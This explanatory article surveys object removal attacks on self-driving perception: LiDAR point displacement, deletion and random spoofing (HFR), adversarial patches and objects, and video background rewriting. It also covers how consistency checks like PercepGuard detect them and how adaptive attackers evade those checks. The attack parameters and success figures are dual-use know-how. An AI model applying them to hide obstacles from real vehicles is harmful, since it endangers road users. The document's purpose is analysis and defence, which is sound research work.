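# Object removal attacks on autonomous driving perception, and why single-sensor consistency checks miss them

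## How a self-driving car builds its list of objects, and three ways to falsify it

An object removal attack makes a self-driving car's perception system miss a real object, such as another car or a pedestrian. Papers also call it a hiding attack or a disappearance attack. Perception is the software that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which the car relies on for everything it does next. Many defences of perception are consistency checks, which raise an alarm when two pieces of evidence that should agree do not, for example when something labelled "pedestrian" moves at the speed of a car. Many of these checks start from a detected object, so they cannot check an object that the system never detected. The size of this gap depends on what other evidence the car has, and therefore on how it builds its description of the road.

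Suppose a self-driving car, which the literature calls the ego vehicle, is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a broken-down car is stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead. The ego vehicle's sensors and brakes work, but its software does not report the stopped car. The ego vehicle therefore keeps its speed and will reach the stopped car in four seconds.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, describes the software as a chain of three modules. Perception interprets the sensor data, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception affects the braking even if planning and control work as designed.

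### What the sensors measure

A camera captures colour, texture and lettering in fine detail, so it is good for telling a van from a lorry or reading a sign. But a single flat image contains no direct measurement of distance, and cameras work poorly in low light.

A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in 3D space, and a full scan gives a point cloud. The rear of the stopped car appears in the point cloud as a cluster of points above the road surface.

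Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its resolution is much coarser, but fog and rain affect it far less. It also uses the Doppler shift of the echo to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. For the stopped car that would be 15 metres per second, roughly the same as for a road sign or a gantry further along.

Not every car uses all three sensors. OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the car in front from camera images, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. Autoware, an open-source driving system, by default detects road users with LiDAR alone and uses cameras for traffic lights, according to its *Perception component reference implementation design*. Cameras and radar help detect objects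 only in other configurations.

### From measurements to a list

A detector is usually a neural network that takes one image or one point cloud and returns candidate objects. Khan and colleagues write the output of a camera detector as a set

$$D_C = \{(b, \text{class}, s)\}$$

in which $b$ is a box around the object, "class" is a label such as car or pedestrian, and $s$ is a confidence score. A LiDAR detector returns boxes with scores too, but in three dimensions. Some detectors work in two stages: they first mark regions that might hold an object, called region proposals, and then decide what each region holds. Others, such as the widely used YOLO family, do both in one pass.

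The software then discards candidates whose score falls below a threshold. In Autoware the threshold is 0.35 for the standard LiDAR detector, CenterPoint, and 0.2 for a camera detector called BEVDet. If CenterPoint normally gives the stopped car a score of 0.8 and something lowers it to 0.3, the car is missing from the detector's output even though the network produced a candidate for it. An attacker therefore only has to weaken the evidence for the car, which is much easier than erasing that evidence completely.

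A lower threshold would bring the car back, but it would also let in more false detections, as the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) notes. A self-driving car that braked for every low-scoring candidate would be unusable. *ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a partial solution that has since become central to the field. It keeps the low-scoring boxes and accepts one if it fits an object that the system is already following. This helps the system keep following a car that was plainly visible a moment ago, but it doesn't help with a car that never scored well.

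This leaves the object list, which gives a box, a class and a confidence score for each object found at one moment. The list gains more detail before it reaches the planner. In Autoware's published interface, each entry has an ID, a probability that the object exists, a class with a confidence level, a shape, a position with speed and acceleration, and predicted paths. ROS's *ObjectClassification* message definition lists the available classes, which include cars, trucks and pedestrians, as well as "unknown" and a class for things that a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf.

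The speeds and paths come from a tracker, which links boxes from successive moments that seem to belong to the same object into a sequence called a track. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) represents each box in a camera track by four numbers $(x, y, h, w)$, the coordinates of its centre and its height and width. Autoware's tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, matches those predictions with the new boxes, and updates the matched tracks. It also drops old tracks and starts new ones for unmatched boxes, and it publishes the result ten times a second. It can keep tracking an object through a short gap in the detections, but only if it already had a track for that object.

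If the car has several kinds of sensor, their data must meet somewhere, and engineers call this fusion. Early fusion combines the raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and runs one detector on the mixture. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges the lists. A typical late-fusion rule, in the notation of Khan and colleagues, matches a LiDAR box $b_L$ with a camera box $b_C$ when

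$$\text{IoU}(\text{Proj}(b_L), b_C) > \tau$$

Proj projects the three-dimensional box onto the image, and IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The rule does not cover unmatched boxes. If the camera detector finds the stopped car and the LiDAR detector does not, another rule has to determine whether the car goes on the list. In Autoware, this depends partly on a configuration file. The tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, and the file sets whether each stream may start a new track and whether the tracker should use its estimates of existence, size, class and orientation. So even if a second sensor detects an obstacle, the planner may not receive it.

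### What the planner does with the list

Autoware's obstacle-stop module shows how directly the car's behaviour follows from the list. According to ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module package from autoware_core repo*, the module filters the obstacles it receives, keeping those of a relevant type that are close enough to the planned path. It then inserts a stopping point in front of the obstacle and calculates how hard the car would have to brake to stop there. If the required braking exceeds a set limit, the module cancels the stop, because it is not intended for emergency braking.

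Because of that last step, it matters when an object appears on the list as well as whether it appears. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes a deceleration of $v^2/2d$. An ego vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second with 60 metres of warning must brake at about 1.9 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. If the stopped car appears on the list only when it is 15 metres away, the ego vehicle must brake at 7.5 m/s², a full emergency stop. An attack that hides the car for three seconds and then fails may therefore still cause a collision, unless a separate emergency system intervenes.

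### Misclassification, creation and removal

Man and colleagues sort attacks on object detection by the attacker's goal. Misclassification changes the class of an object on the list. Creation adds an entry for an object that does not exist. Removal takes a real object off the list, or keeps it from getting there. Applied to the stopped car, with invented but plausible values:

| Attack | Object list | Likely response |
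|---|---|---|
| None | Car, 60 m ahead, stationary | Gentle stop |
| Misclassification | Pedestrian, 60 m ahead, stationary | A stop, for the wrong reason |
| Creation | Car at 60 m, plus a phantom at 20 m | Hard braking for the phantom |
| Removal | No entry | Continues at 15 m/s |

The categories in the table overlap. If an attack relabels the stopped car as something safe to drive over, a planner that filters by object type may ignore it, which has the same effect as removal even though the entry remains. An attack can also falsify the car's position without changing its entry or label in any other way. Chen and colleagues altered the image region around the lead vehicle in recorded driving video and measured how far OpenPilot's distance estimate moved. For vehicles within 20 metres, their strongest method produced an average error of 34 metres, against 0.3 metres for random noise. For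 braking purposes, listing a car at 49 metres when it is 15 metres away is nearly as bad as leaving it off the list.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), a study of LiDAR detectors, reports that researchers tend to regard removal as worse than creation because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. The reasoning is that a planner usually responds to a false entry by slowing down. When an entry is missing, the planner gets the same list it would get on an empty road, and the correct response is to drive on.

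Man and colleagues rank the goals differently, calling misclassification "equally severe". Their example is a car that stops on a highway because its software mistakes the car in front for a person. That could kill someone, but only if fast traffic is close behind, and those drivers can still see the braking car and react. A car that has lost an obstacle from its list can hit it just by continuing to drive. Removal therefore seems more dangerous in general, though not in every scene.

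*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports an attack on a real vehicle running an unmodified production driving system. The attack suppressed the laser returns from an obstacle, and the vehicle hit it. The system fused the LiDAR data with data from cameras, which the attack left untouched, but the cameras did not prevent the collision. This would fit a system that relies heavily on LiDAR for the shape and position of obstacles. The attack used malware inside the LiDAR, so the attacker had more access than is assumed in most research, but what happens after the points disappear does not depend on how they were removed.

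Some planners receive more than the object list, so they may still react to an object missing from it. Autoware's *Perception component design* also sends the planner obstacle points, which are the LiDAR points left after the software removes the ground. It calls them "more primitive than detected objects", and they need no class or confidence score. In the default configuration, a simple clustering step also groups these points into unlabeled objects, which go to the tracker alongside the neural network's detections. An attack that fools only the network may therefore leave the stopped car detectable from these points. An attack that deletes the points removes that evidence too.

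### Measuring a defence

Two rates measure how well a defence recognises attacks. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks on which it raises an alarm. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal cases on which it raises one. Both depend on the attacker, and the hardest to defend against is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it.

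An experiment by Man and colleagues shows the difference. Their defence, PercepGuard, compares an object's class with the way its box moves and changes shape. They tested it on recorded driving video, digitally adding a patch to each car so that the detector would label the car a person. With the largest standard patch, attackers who did not know about PercepGuard changed the label in 93% of cases, and PercepGuard caught every one. Adaptive attackers changed the label in 87.6% of cases, and the detection rate fell to 85.67%. An attack succeeds if it changes the label and also escapes detection, so the success rate is

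$$0.876 \times (1 - 0.8567) \approx 0.126$$

Out of 1,000 attacked cars, 876 get the wrong label, PercepGuard flags about 750 of those, and about 126 get through.

The false alarm rate on the same kind of video was 5%, which is high when attacks are rare. If one object in 10,000 were under attack, there would be about 500 false alarms for each real attack, and a car that reacted drastically to every alarm would itself be dangerous. Both rates also apply only to the attacks tested. PercepGuard's 85.67% was measured on cars relabelled as people, so we can't infer from it how well PercepGuard detects attacks that make cars vanish.

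### Who the attacker is

Threat models, which set out what an attacker can do, usually assume an outsider. The outsider can change the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern or an odd-shaped object where the sensors will pick it up, or can act on a sensor from a distance with light, sound or radio waves. Man and colleagues rule out access to the CAN bus, the internal network over which the car's control units exchange messages, because someone who can write to it can potentially take over the whole car and has no need to deceive its perception. They also assume that the car's hardware and software are trustworthy, which excludes malware inside a sensor.

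Within those limits, many studies assume a strong attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters. This is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees at most the detector's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar mostly assume white-box access. Only 15 of the studies included real-world tests. Man and colleagues even assume an attacker who can tamper with any combination of sensors at once, though they consider a precisely synchronised attack on three sensors extremely difficult.

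## How attacks make a real object disappear

A car stopped 60 metres ahead reflects light and laser pulses whatever an attacker does. To keep it off the object list, an attack has to interfere somewhere between those reflections and the confidence threshold for reporting an object. Some attacks falsify the distances that the LiDAR measures, and some alter the camera image before the neural network receives it. Others leave the LiDAR measurements correct but lower the score that the network gives the car. The earlier an attack interferes, the less evidence of the car reaches the rest of the system for a defence to use.

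### Moving points off the object

A LiDAR fires each pulse in a known direction and measures only the distance. If $g$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $r$ is the measured distance, the resulting point is $x = r\,g$. False laser light can change $r$ but not $g$, because the direction comes from the LiDAR's own scan. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, model removal attacks on this basis. In slightly simplified notation, the attack turns each point $x$ into

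$$x' = \begin{cases} r'\,g & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r'$ is the false distance and $p$ is the chance that the attack affects that direction. In their measurements on one LiDAR, $p$ was almost 1 at the centre of the affected area and fell towards its edges. An attacker can therefore slide points towards the LiDAR or away from it, but never sideways. What distinguishes the main LiDAR attacks is where the points end up.

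The earliest version of the attack moves the object's points behind it. LiDARs on self-driving cars usually record only the strongest return in each direction. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, worked out what happens if a false return is stronger than the real one and corresponds to a greater distance. The LiDAR then records a point behind a stopped car instead of on its bumper. If this happens to enough points, the dense surface that the detector has learned to recognise thins out, and the detector's score for the car drops.

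Simulations of this attack used 3,769 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The simulated attacker could move at most 200 randomly chosen points per object, all within a sector 10 degrees wide. The table gives the average precision of two LiDAR detectors on objects of moderate difficulty. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

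| Object | PointRCNN, no attack | PointRCNN, 200 points moved | Point-GNN, no attack | Point-GNN, 200 points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 78.6 | 31.1 | 88.8 | 28.0 |
| Pedestrian | 54.9 | 19.0 | 70.3 | 26.6 |
| Cyclist | 56.3 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 3.7 |

Moving just 10 points cut PointRCNN's score for cars from 78.6 to 65.1, though it made almost no difference to Point-GNN's score for pedestrians.

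Some of the drop may come from inaccurate boxes rather than missing ones. The benchmark counts a car as found only if the detector's box and the true box have an IoU of at least 0.7. If the displaced points shift the box backwards or stretch it enough to bring the IoU below 0.7, the benchmark records a miss, even though a planner would still receive a car in roughly the right place.

The attack is also weaker at close range, where hiding an object matters most. An object's apparent width and height both shrink with distance, so the number of points on it falls roughly with the square of the distance. The stopped car returns about sixteen times as many points at 15 metres as at 60, so a budget of 200 points may cover all of it at 60 metres but only a fraction of it close up. Consistent with this, Hau and colleagues found the largest losses among small and distant objects, and they concede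 that random selection does not drastically reduce detection of objects just ahead. If the stopped car reappeared on the list at 30 metres, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 3.75 m/s², which is hard but well short of an emergency stop. Hau and colleagues suggest that a smarter choice of points might do more damage, but they did not test one.

### Deleting the points

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, moved the points toward the sensor instead. LiDARs are inaccurate at very short range, and they pick up stray reflections from rain or the ego vehicle's roof, so the sensor discards points closer than some minimum distance. The software that passes on its data usually applies a similar filter, and so does the driving system. A false return inside this minimum distance displaces the genuine return from the stopped car, and the filter then discards the false return,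 leaving no points in that direction. An engineer could set the software's minimum to zero, but the sensor's built-in minimum would remain, and users usually can't change it.

An attacker can carry out this attack without knowing anything about the neural network, because the evidence of the object is gone before the network runs. The attacker must still know enough about the LiDAR to control where the false points land.

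Cao and colleagues measured how much of an object an attacker must remove to hide it. They took 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians from KITTI, at distances of 6 to 28 metres, and chose ones that a detector normally finds with high confidence, which are harder to hide. They then deleted all lidar points in a sector around each object and widened the sector one degree at a time. On average, PointPillars, a widely used detector, stopped detecting pedestrians when the sector was 2 degrees wide and vehicles when it was 6 degrees wide. For the network in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the sector had to be 3 degrees wide for pedestrians and 15 for vehicles. For Autoware, it had to be 8 degrees wide for pedestrians and 23 for vehicles.

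The difference is partly due to how each system detects objects. PointPillars and Apollo score their candidates, and a score can fall below the threshold while part of the object is still in the point cloud. The version of Autoware in this test grouped neighbouring points into clusters without scoring them, so a few remaining points could still count as an obstacle. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Cao and colleagues counted an attack on Autoware as successful only when the cluster was empty. Still, it supports the earlier point that Autoware's unlabelled obstacle points can remain when the network fails.

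The same study tested three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. The attack did not alter the camera images. The table gives the share of objects detected, first without an attack and then with an attack sector wide enough to cover the whole object.

| Fusion model | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, attack | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 72% | 6% | 73% | 4% |
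| AVOD | 82% | 8% | 80% | 3% |
| Autoware's fusion | 44% | 0% | 63% | 0% |

It may seem odd that an intact camera image helped so little. Frustum-ConvNet even starts from the camera: it takes region proposals from the image and then looks for LiDAR points in the matching cone of space. But it needs those points to place a three-dimensional box, and the cone is empty. AVOD merges features from both sensors before it decides. Autoware's fusion confirms an obstacle only if the LiDAR and camera detections overlap by at least half, so an object that only the camera detects never qualifies. All three treat LiDAR as necessary, and under such a rule a second sensor can't rescue an object that the first has lost. (Autoware's zero is a less dramatic fall than it looks, since this fusion missed more than half of the vehicles before any attack.)

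The study's best-known result is a 92.7% success rate against a moving car, where success means that at least 90% of the target object's points disappeared. The car drove at about 5 km/h, roughly walking pace, towards a traffic cone, which Cao and colleagues used for safety reasons. All of the cone's points disappeared in 83.6% of cases. The test shows that the attack can follow a moving LiDAR, but not that it would work in traffic.

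In a simulator, Apollo drove a virtual car that accelerated to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stationary car at a crossing. Without the attack, it stopped more than 10 metres short. With the obstacle's points deleted, it kept accelerating and hit the obstacle, in some runs even though the obstacle was inside the deleted sector for only 40% of the journey. Once an obstacle reappears, the car can avoid it only if there is enough room to stop. By the formula from the previous section, a car at 32 km/h with full emergency braking of 7.5 m/s² needs just over 5 metres, plus whatever distance it covers before the software reacts. The simulations assumed a perfect attack that deleted every point in the sector.

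### Leaving the data intact and lowering the score

An attacker can also let the sensor record the car correctly and cause the failure inside the neural network. The network computes a confidence score from the pixels or points in and around the object, using a calculation tuned during training to suit ordinary scenes. An unusual pattern or shape can lower the score much more than its size would suggest, even without covering the object.

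Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, write the attacker's goal for a camera as

$$\min_{\hat I} \sum_{y \in T} S(y \mid \hat I)$$

where $\hat I$ is the altered image, $T$ is the set of objects to hide and $S$ is the score that the detector gives each of them. The attacker looks for the alteration that makes these scores as low as possible, while the rest of the image stays much as it was. Their own attack rewrites the video, but the formula also describes a printed patch or a camouflage pattern, which alters the image by altering the scene. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how each part of the pattern affects the score. Without it, the attacker has to try many variations and keep the ones that lower it.

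The same idea works in three dimensions. According to Hau and colleagues, Tu and colleagues designed objects to sit on top of a vehicle. The LiDAR measures both accurately, yet the detector missed the vehicle in 80% of cases. One version of the method used the detector's internal parameters. The other used only its output and improved the object's shape with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far.

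Some attacks fall between this route and the earlier ones, because they falsify LiDAR data but rely on a weakness in the network. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes *PLA-LiDAR*, which adds false points that suppress the network's box proposals near the target. Hau and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues, who defeated detection in 95% of cases by altering at most 150 points. An attacker can therefore sometimes hide an object by adding a little misleading data, without removing the real data.

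This is the most hopeful case for a defender, because the object is still in the data. Hasan and colleagues note that a person looking at the image may still recognise it, or another kind of sensor may detect it, though attackers have tried to fool both camera and LiDAR with a single object. The attack is also limited in practice, because the attacker would have to attach something to the stopped car or place something on the road near it. Cao and colleagues add that such objects only work if the attacker builds them extremely accurately.

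### Degrading or rewriting the image

Camera attacks can also destroy the image data that shows an object. The crude way is to overload the camera with light, which washes out part of the image. This removes the car's outline, but anyone who looks at the image can see the damage.

Rewriting the image is far less conspicuous. The attack by Hasan and colleagues finds each pedestrian in a video frame, searches for the most recent earlier frame in which nobody stood in that spot, then pastes the old background over the person and blends the edges. The detector reports no pedestrian because it is correctly processing an image of an empty crossing.

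A test of this attack used footage from an intersection in South Carolina, with 191 frames at each of two resolutions. At the lower resolution, a detector from the YOLO family reported 97.59% fewer pedestrians after the attack, and it reported none in 94.48% of attacked frames. At the higher resolution, the figures were 91.21% and 88.96%. The detector had found more pedestrians at that resolution before the attack, and the attack lacked a clean background for some of them. Against Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, the attack removed about 87% of detections. Many of the remaining detections were false. Faster R-CNN had mistaken bits of background for people, and it did so again because the attack replaced those bits with the same background.

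These numbers are biased in the attack's favour for two reasons. The study left out frames for which no clean background existed. Also, in each test the same detector seems to have located the pedestrians for the attack and judged the result, so anyone it missed at the start could stay in the picture without counting as a failure. Speed is less of an obstacle. Processing took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, while the safety messages that such intersections send to cars can be delayed by at most 0.1 seconds. Three existing tools for detecting doctored images did little better than chance on the altered frames.

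The attack's assumptions limit it more. The cameras were fixed to roadside equipment, and the attack only works if the camera hasn't moved, because it reuses old pixels from the same position in the image. From a moving car, the background at that position changes with every frame. The attacker also has to get into the system and alter the frames before they reach the detector. Most research on self-driving cars rules out such access, as the previous section explained. Hasan and colleagues argue that it is more plausible for roadside computers, which are numerous and stay in one place. An attack on a roadside computer would affect a car only indirectly, for example if the car relied on a message that the crossing was clear.

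### Newer LiDARs and faster cars

The LiDAR attacks may not work outside the laboratory. Cao and colleagues ran their physical tests on a single LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a "fingerprint", a pattern by which the sensor identifies its own light. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but they also prevent an attacker from controlling where a false point lands, which the deletion attack requires. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues concluded that the deletion attack does not work on any of the newer LiDARs they examined.

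An attacker who only wants to hide a car doesn't need that control, because moving the points anywhere else is enough. The same study introduced an attack, HFR, that replaces the true distances with random ones, so $r'$ in the formula above becomes a random number. Some points land so close or so far away that the sensor drops them, and the rest scatter along their rays, so the points no longer form the shape of a car.

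HFR removed 80% and 91% of the points in the affected area on two newer LiDARs that vary their timing. On a third, it removed 25% overall, but much more in the central band where road users appear. It barely affected a fourth, which works at an unusual wavelength. On the one LiDAR with fingerprinting, it removed only 2% of the points. Compared with the old VLP-16, varied timing reduced the attack's success in hiding a vehicle from the detectors by 35% on average, and fingerprinting reduced it by 63%. These figures count an attack as successful only if no detected box overlaps the real vehicle at all. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars in front of the LiDAR for more than 10 seconds.

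Fingerprinting didn't protect LiDARs for long. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested two LiDARs that use it. The HFR attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. A modified attack that concentrates on that area removed 96% of them on one LiDAR and all of them on the other. The area was 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, large enough to contain almost any road user more than 6 metres away. In one test, a real car 12 metres away went undetected 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

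The same study tested attacks at a realistic speed, using a real car driving at 60 km/h and starting the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. Earlier physical attacks had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 metres. HFR hid the target in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, the study's assumed braking distance at that speed. The modified attack succeeded every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away.

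At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a car goes from 110 to 20 metres away from an obstacle in 5.4 seconds. If the obstacle reappears at 20 metres, the car must brake at about 7 m/s² to avoid hitting it, even if it reacts instantly. If it reappears at 40 metres, half that deceleration is enough. The modified attack, which defeats the better sensors, therefore left the car a reasonable chance of stopping in these tests, while HFR left it almost none.

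The study also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving. The vehicle failed to detect a mock car the size of an SUV and ran into it. According to the project page of Sato and colleagues, this test took place at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to prevent damage and injury. It showed that the driving software can drive the vehicle into an object that the detector misses, while the tests at 60 km/h measured only what the detector missed. It would be surprising if the attack didn't also cause a collision at 60 km/h. A production car has more sensors and safeguards than the test vehicle had, which might prevent one, but cameras did not protect the production vehicle in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*.

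The benchmark *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) applied the removal rates measured by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues to recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and ran nine current detectors on the altered data. Several combine successive scans, and one combines LiDAR with a camera. When the attack covered a sector of 20 degrees, where it removes every point, the detectors missed the target in 94% to 100% of cases, and the one with a camera missed it every time.

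The attack was considerably less effective when removal was incomplete. In a 60-degree sector, it removes only 90% of the points, and the miss rate ranged from 77% for the weakest detectors to 50% for the strongest, PTT, which uses 32 successive scans. The remaining 10% of points were evidently enough for at least the better detectors to find many of the targets.

The danger is probably lower than these miss rates of 94% to 100% suggest. Zhang and colleagues counted a target as missed if no box reached an IoU of 0.7 with it, so a badly placed box counts as a disappearance. They also counted only moments when the simulated attack took effect, although in practice it sometimes fails. They haven't yet checked the results with a physical attack. The finding that complete removal defeats every design they tried still seems solid, since a LiDAR-only detector has nothing left to detect.

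The results also show that a standard evaluation could easily overlook the problem. CenterPoint, Autoware's standard LiDAR detector, missed every target in the 20-degree attack. Its overall benchmark score fell only from 65.7 to 62.4, because the attack hid one vehicle at a time, during about half of each recording, and did not affect most other objects.

Making detectors more sensitive makes real objects harder to hide but phantoms easier to create, a dilemma similar to the one over the confidence threshold. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues noted this trade-off in some versions of PointPillars, which they found could recognise a vehicle from as few as 10 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that, across their nine detectors, those that resisted removal best tended to be the most vulnerable to creation attacks ($R^2 = 0.87$).

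A missing LiDAR detection does not always end in a crash. According to the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), it can lead to one only if the LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion and the interference is almost continuous. The tests at 60 km/h suggest that attackers can now sustain such interference for several seconds. Whether the LiDAR dominates depends on the design of the car.

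### What is left in the raw data

Even a successful removal attack leaves traces in the scan, but those left by HFR are hard to use. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that the affected data is close to random noise and that no statistical test on the point cloud alone can separate false points from genuine ones. Noticing that part of the scan has turned into noise may still be much easier than recovering the car from it, although the difficulty of separating the points has led many to believe that no later processing of the data can defend against such attacks.

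The table covers only the sensor under attack. In most of these experiments, any other sensors on the car still recorded the object normally.

| How the object disappears | What remains of the object | Other traces in the same data |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points move behind it | A thinned-out surface | Stray points further along the same rays, where the object should block the laser |
| LiDAR points vanish through filtering | Nothing, if the attack covers the whole object | An empty sector, without ground or background |
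| LiDAR points scatter at random (HFR) | Few or no points in the right place | Noise in place of recognisable shapes |
| An added object lowers the LiDAR detector's score | Nearly all its points | The points of the added object |
| A patch lowers the camera detector's score | The whole object, except under the patch | The patch itself |
| Strong light overloads the camera | Part of the object or nothing | A washed-out area |
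| Old background replaces it in the video | Nothing | A copy of an earlier frame with blended edges |

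## How single-sensor consistency checks work

The best-known single-sensor checks test whether each object the system has already detected looks and moves as its label implies. They get all their information about the surroundings from one kind of sensor, usually a camera. Removal attacks often leave traces in the sensor data, but these checks do not test for them.

The clearest example is PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues designed to work regardless of the attack method. Defences that examine the image usually target one kind of interference, so a new attack may require a new defence. A printed patch, a projector and interference with the camera all change the image differently, but if any of them makes the detector label a car as a person, the output contains the same contradiction between label and movement.

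### Predicting the class from the track

PercepGuard receives no pixels. For each object it takes the class $c$ that the detector assigned and the track

$$B = (b_1, \dots, b_N), \qquad b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of frames in which the system has detected the object. A recurrent neural network then predicts a second class, $c'$, from the track alone. Such a network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary $g$, which it updates with each new box:

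$$g_i = R_\theta(b_i, g_{i-1})$$

$R_\theta$ is the update rule, with parameters $\theta$ learned in training. The check runs as follows:

1. The detector reports a new box for an object that the system is tracking, and the frame count $t$ goes up by one.
2. The network updates $g$.
3. A final layer converts $g$ into a confidence value for each class, and $c'$ is the class with the highest value.
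4. If $t$ has reached a set minimum and $c' \neq c$, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Because $g$ summarises the past, the software never has to process old boxes again.

Four numbers per frame are enough because the boxes around different classes of object differ in shape, position and movement. Man and colleagues found clear differences in BDD100K, a large collection of American dashcam videos. Pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes and mostly appear at the sides of the image, more often on the right, where the pavement is closer. Cars cluster near the centre, and those that start there tend to stay, while pedestrians who start there drift outwards as the camera approaches them.

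These are statistical tendencies with many exceptions, which is why the false alarm rate is 5%. They also depend on the country, so Man and colleagues advise at least some retraining before using a network trained on American roads in Britain.

The network's accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. This estimate may be too low, because the test videos had only five frames per second and five frames therefore covered about a second of driving. At 30 frames per second, a box moves about a sixth as far between frames, so five frames might contain too little movement to tell a car from a person. An ego vehicle at 15 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in 0.17 seconds, but 15 metres in a second.

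### A car labelled as a person

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 mph (48 km/h) a constant distance behind another car. A patch on the car in front makes the detector label it a person. In every frame, the car's bounding box is near the centre of the image, about 60 pixels wide and 50 high.

PercepGuard makes no decision for the first four frames. At the fifth, the network might give "car" a confidence of 78% and "person" 5%, because the box is wider than it is tall and stays in the middle. PercepGuard then raises an alarm because $c'$ is "car" but $c$ is "person". Since the alarm could be false, Man and colleagues recommend passing it to the planner as a warning, not as an instruction to ignore the object.

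The track does not show how fast the ego vehicle is moving. A box that stays the same size at the centre of the image could be a car driving ahead at 30 mph or a person standing in front of a stopped ego vehicle. The decision therefore depends heavily on the shape of the box, which an attacker may be able to change.

### Attackers who know about the check

An adaptive attacker has to achieve two things with the same patch. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the alteration $\Delta$ that solves

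$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta\| + \mu_1 L_{\text{label}}(\Delta) + \mu_2 L_{\text{track}}(\Delta)$$

The first term keeps the alteration small. $L_{\text{label}}$ falls as the detector becomes more confident that the car is a person, and $L_{\text{track}}$ falls as PercepGuard's network becomes more confident of the same thing. The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ balance the terms, and $\mu_2$ is zero for an attacker who does not know about the check.

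The table gives results on BDD100K for three patch sizes in 416 by 416 pixel images. "Relabelled" is the share of cars that the detector classified as a person, and "caught" is PercepGuard's detection rate.

| Patch size in pixels | Unaware attacker: relabelled | Caught | Adaptive attacker: relabelled | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 83.5% | 99.6% | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 | 89.4% | 100% | 80.5% | 90.3% |
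| 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 100% | 87.6% | 85.67% |

Knowing the defence helps an attacker little when the patch is small, because there are too few pixels to change both the label and the box. The largest patch gives the attacker more pixels to change, but it would cover the entire rear of most cars in the dataset.

Man and colleagues also simulated a projector that could alter everything except the sky, more than half of the image. The detection rate fell to 42.35%. By the formula from the first section, the success rate was about 51%. (The paper prints 62.7%, which does not match its own formula.)

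Small changes to the boxes usually don't change the network's prediction. In a separate test on 181 tracks, Man and colleagues altered the boxes directly until the predicted class changed. For more than 87% of the tracks, the altered boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals. An attacker therefore usually has to distort the boxes severely, which becomes easier as the attacker controls more of the image.

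### Adding the car's speed

Speed data would settle the example above. To stay a constant distance ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, a person would have to run at 13.4 metres per second, faster than the fastest sprinters. Man and colleagues therefore added the ego vehicle's velocity and the object's relative velocity to each box. Each velocity has three components, so the network receives ten numbers per frame instead of four.

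This version was tested in Carla, a driving simulator, against adaptive attackers using the largest patch. Some of these attackers could also falsify readings from the speed sensor or the LiDAR, which supplies the relative velocity.

| Sensors falsified | Detection rate | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
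| All three | 72.74% | 24.76% |

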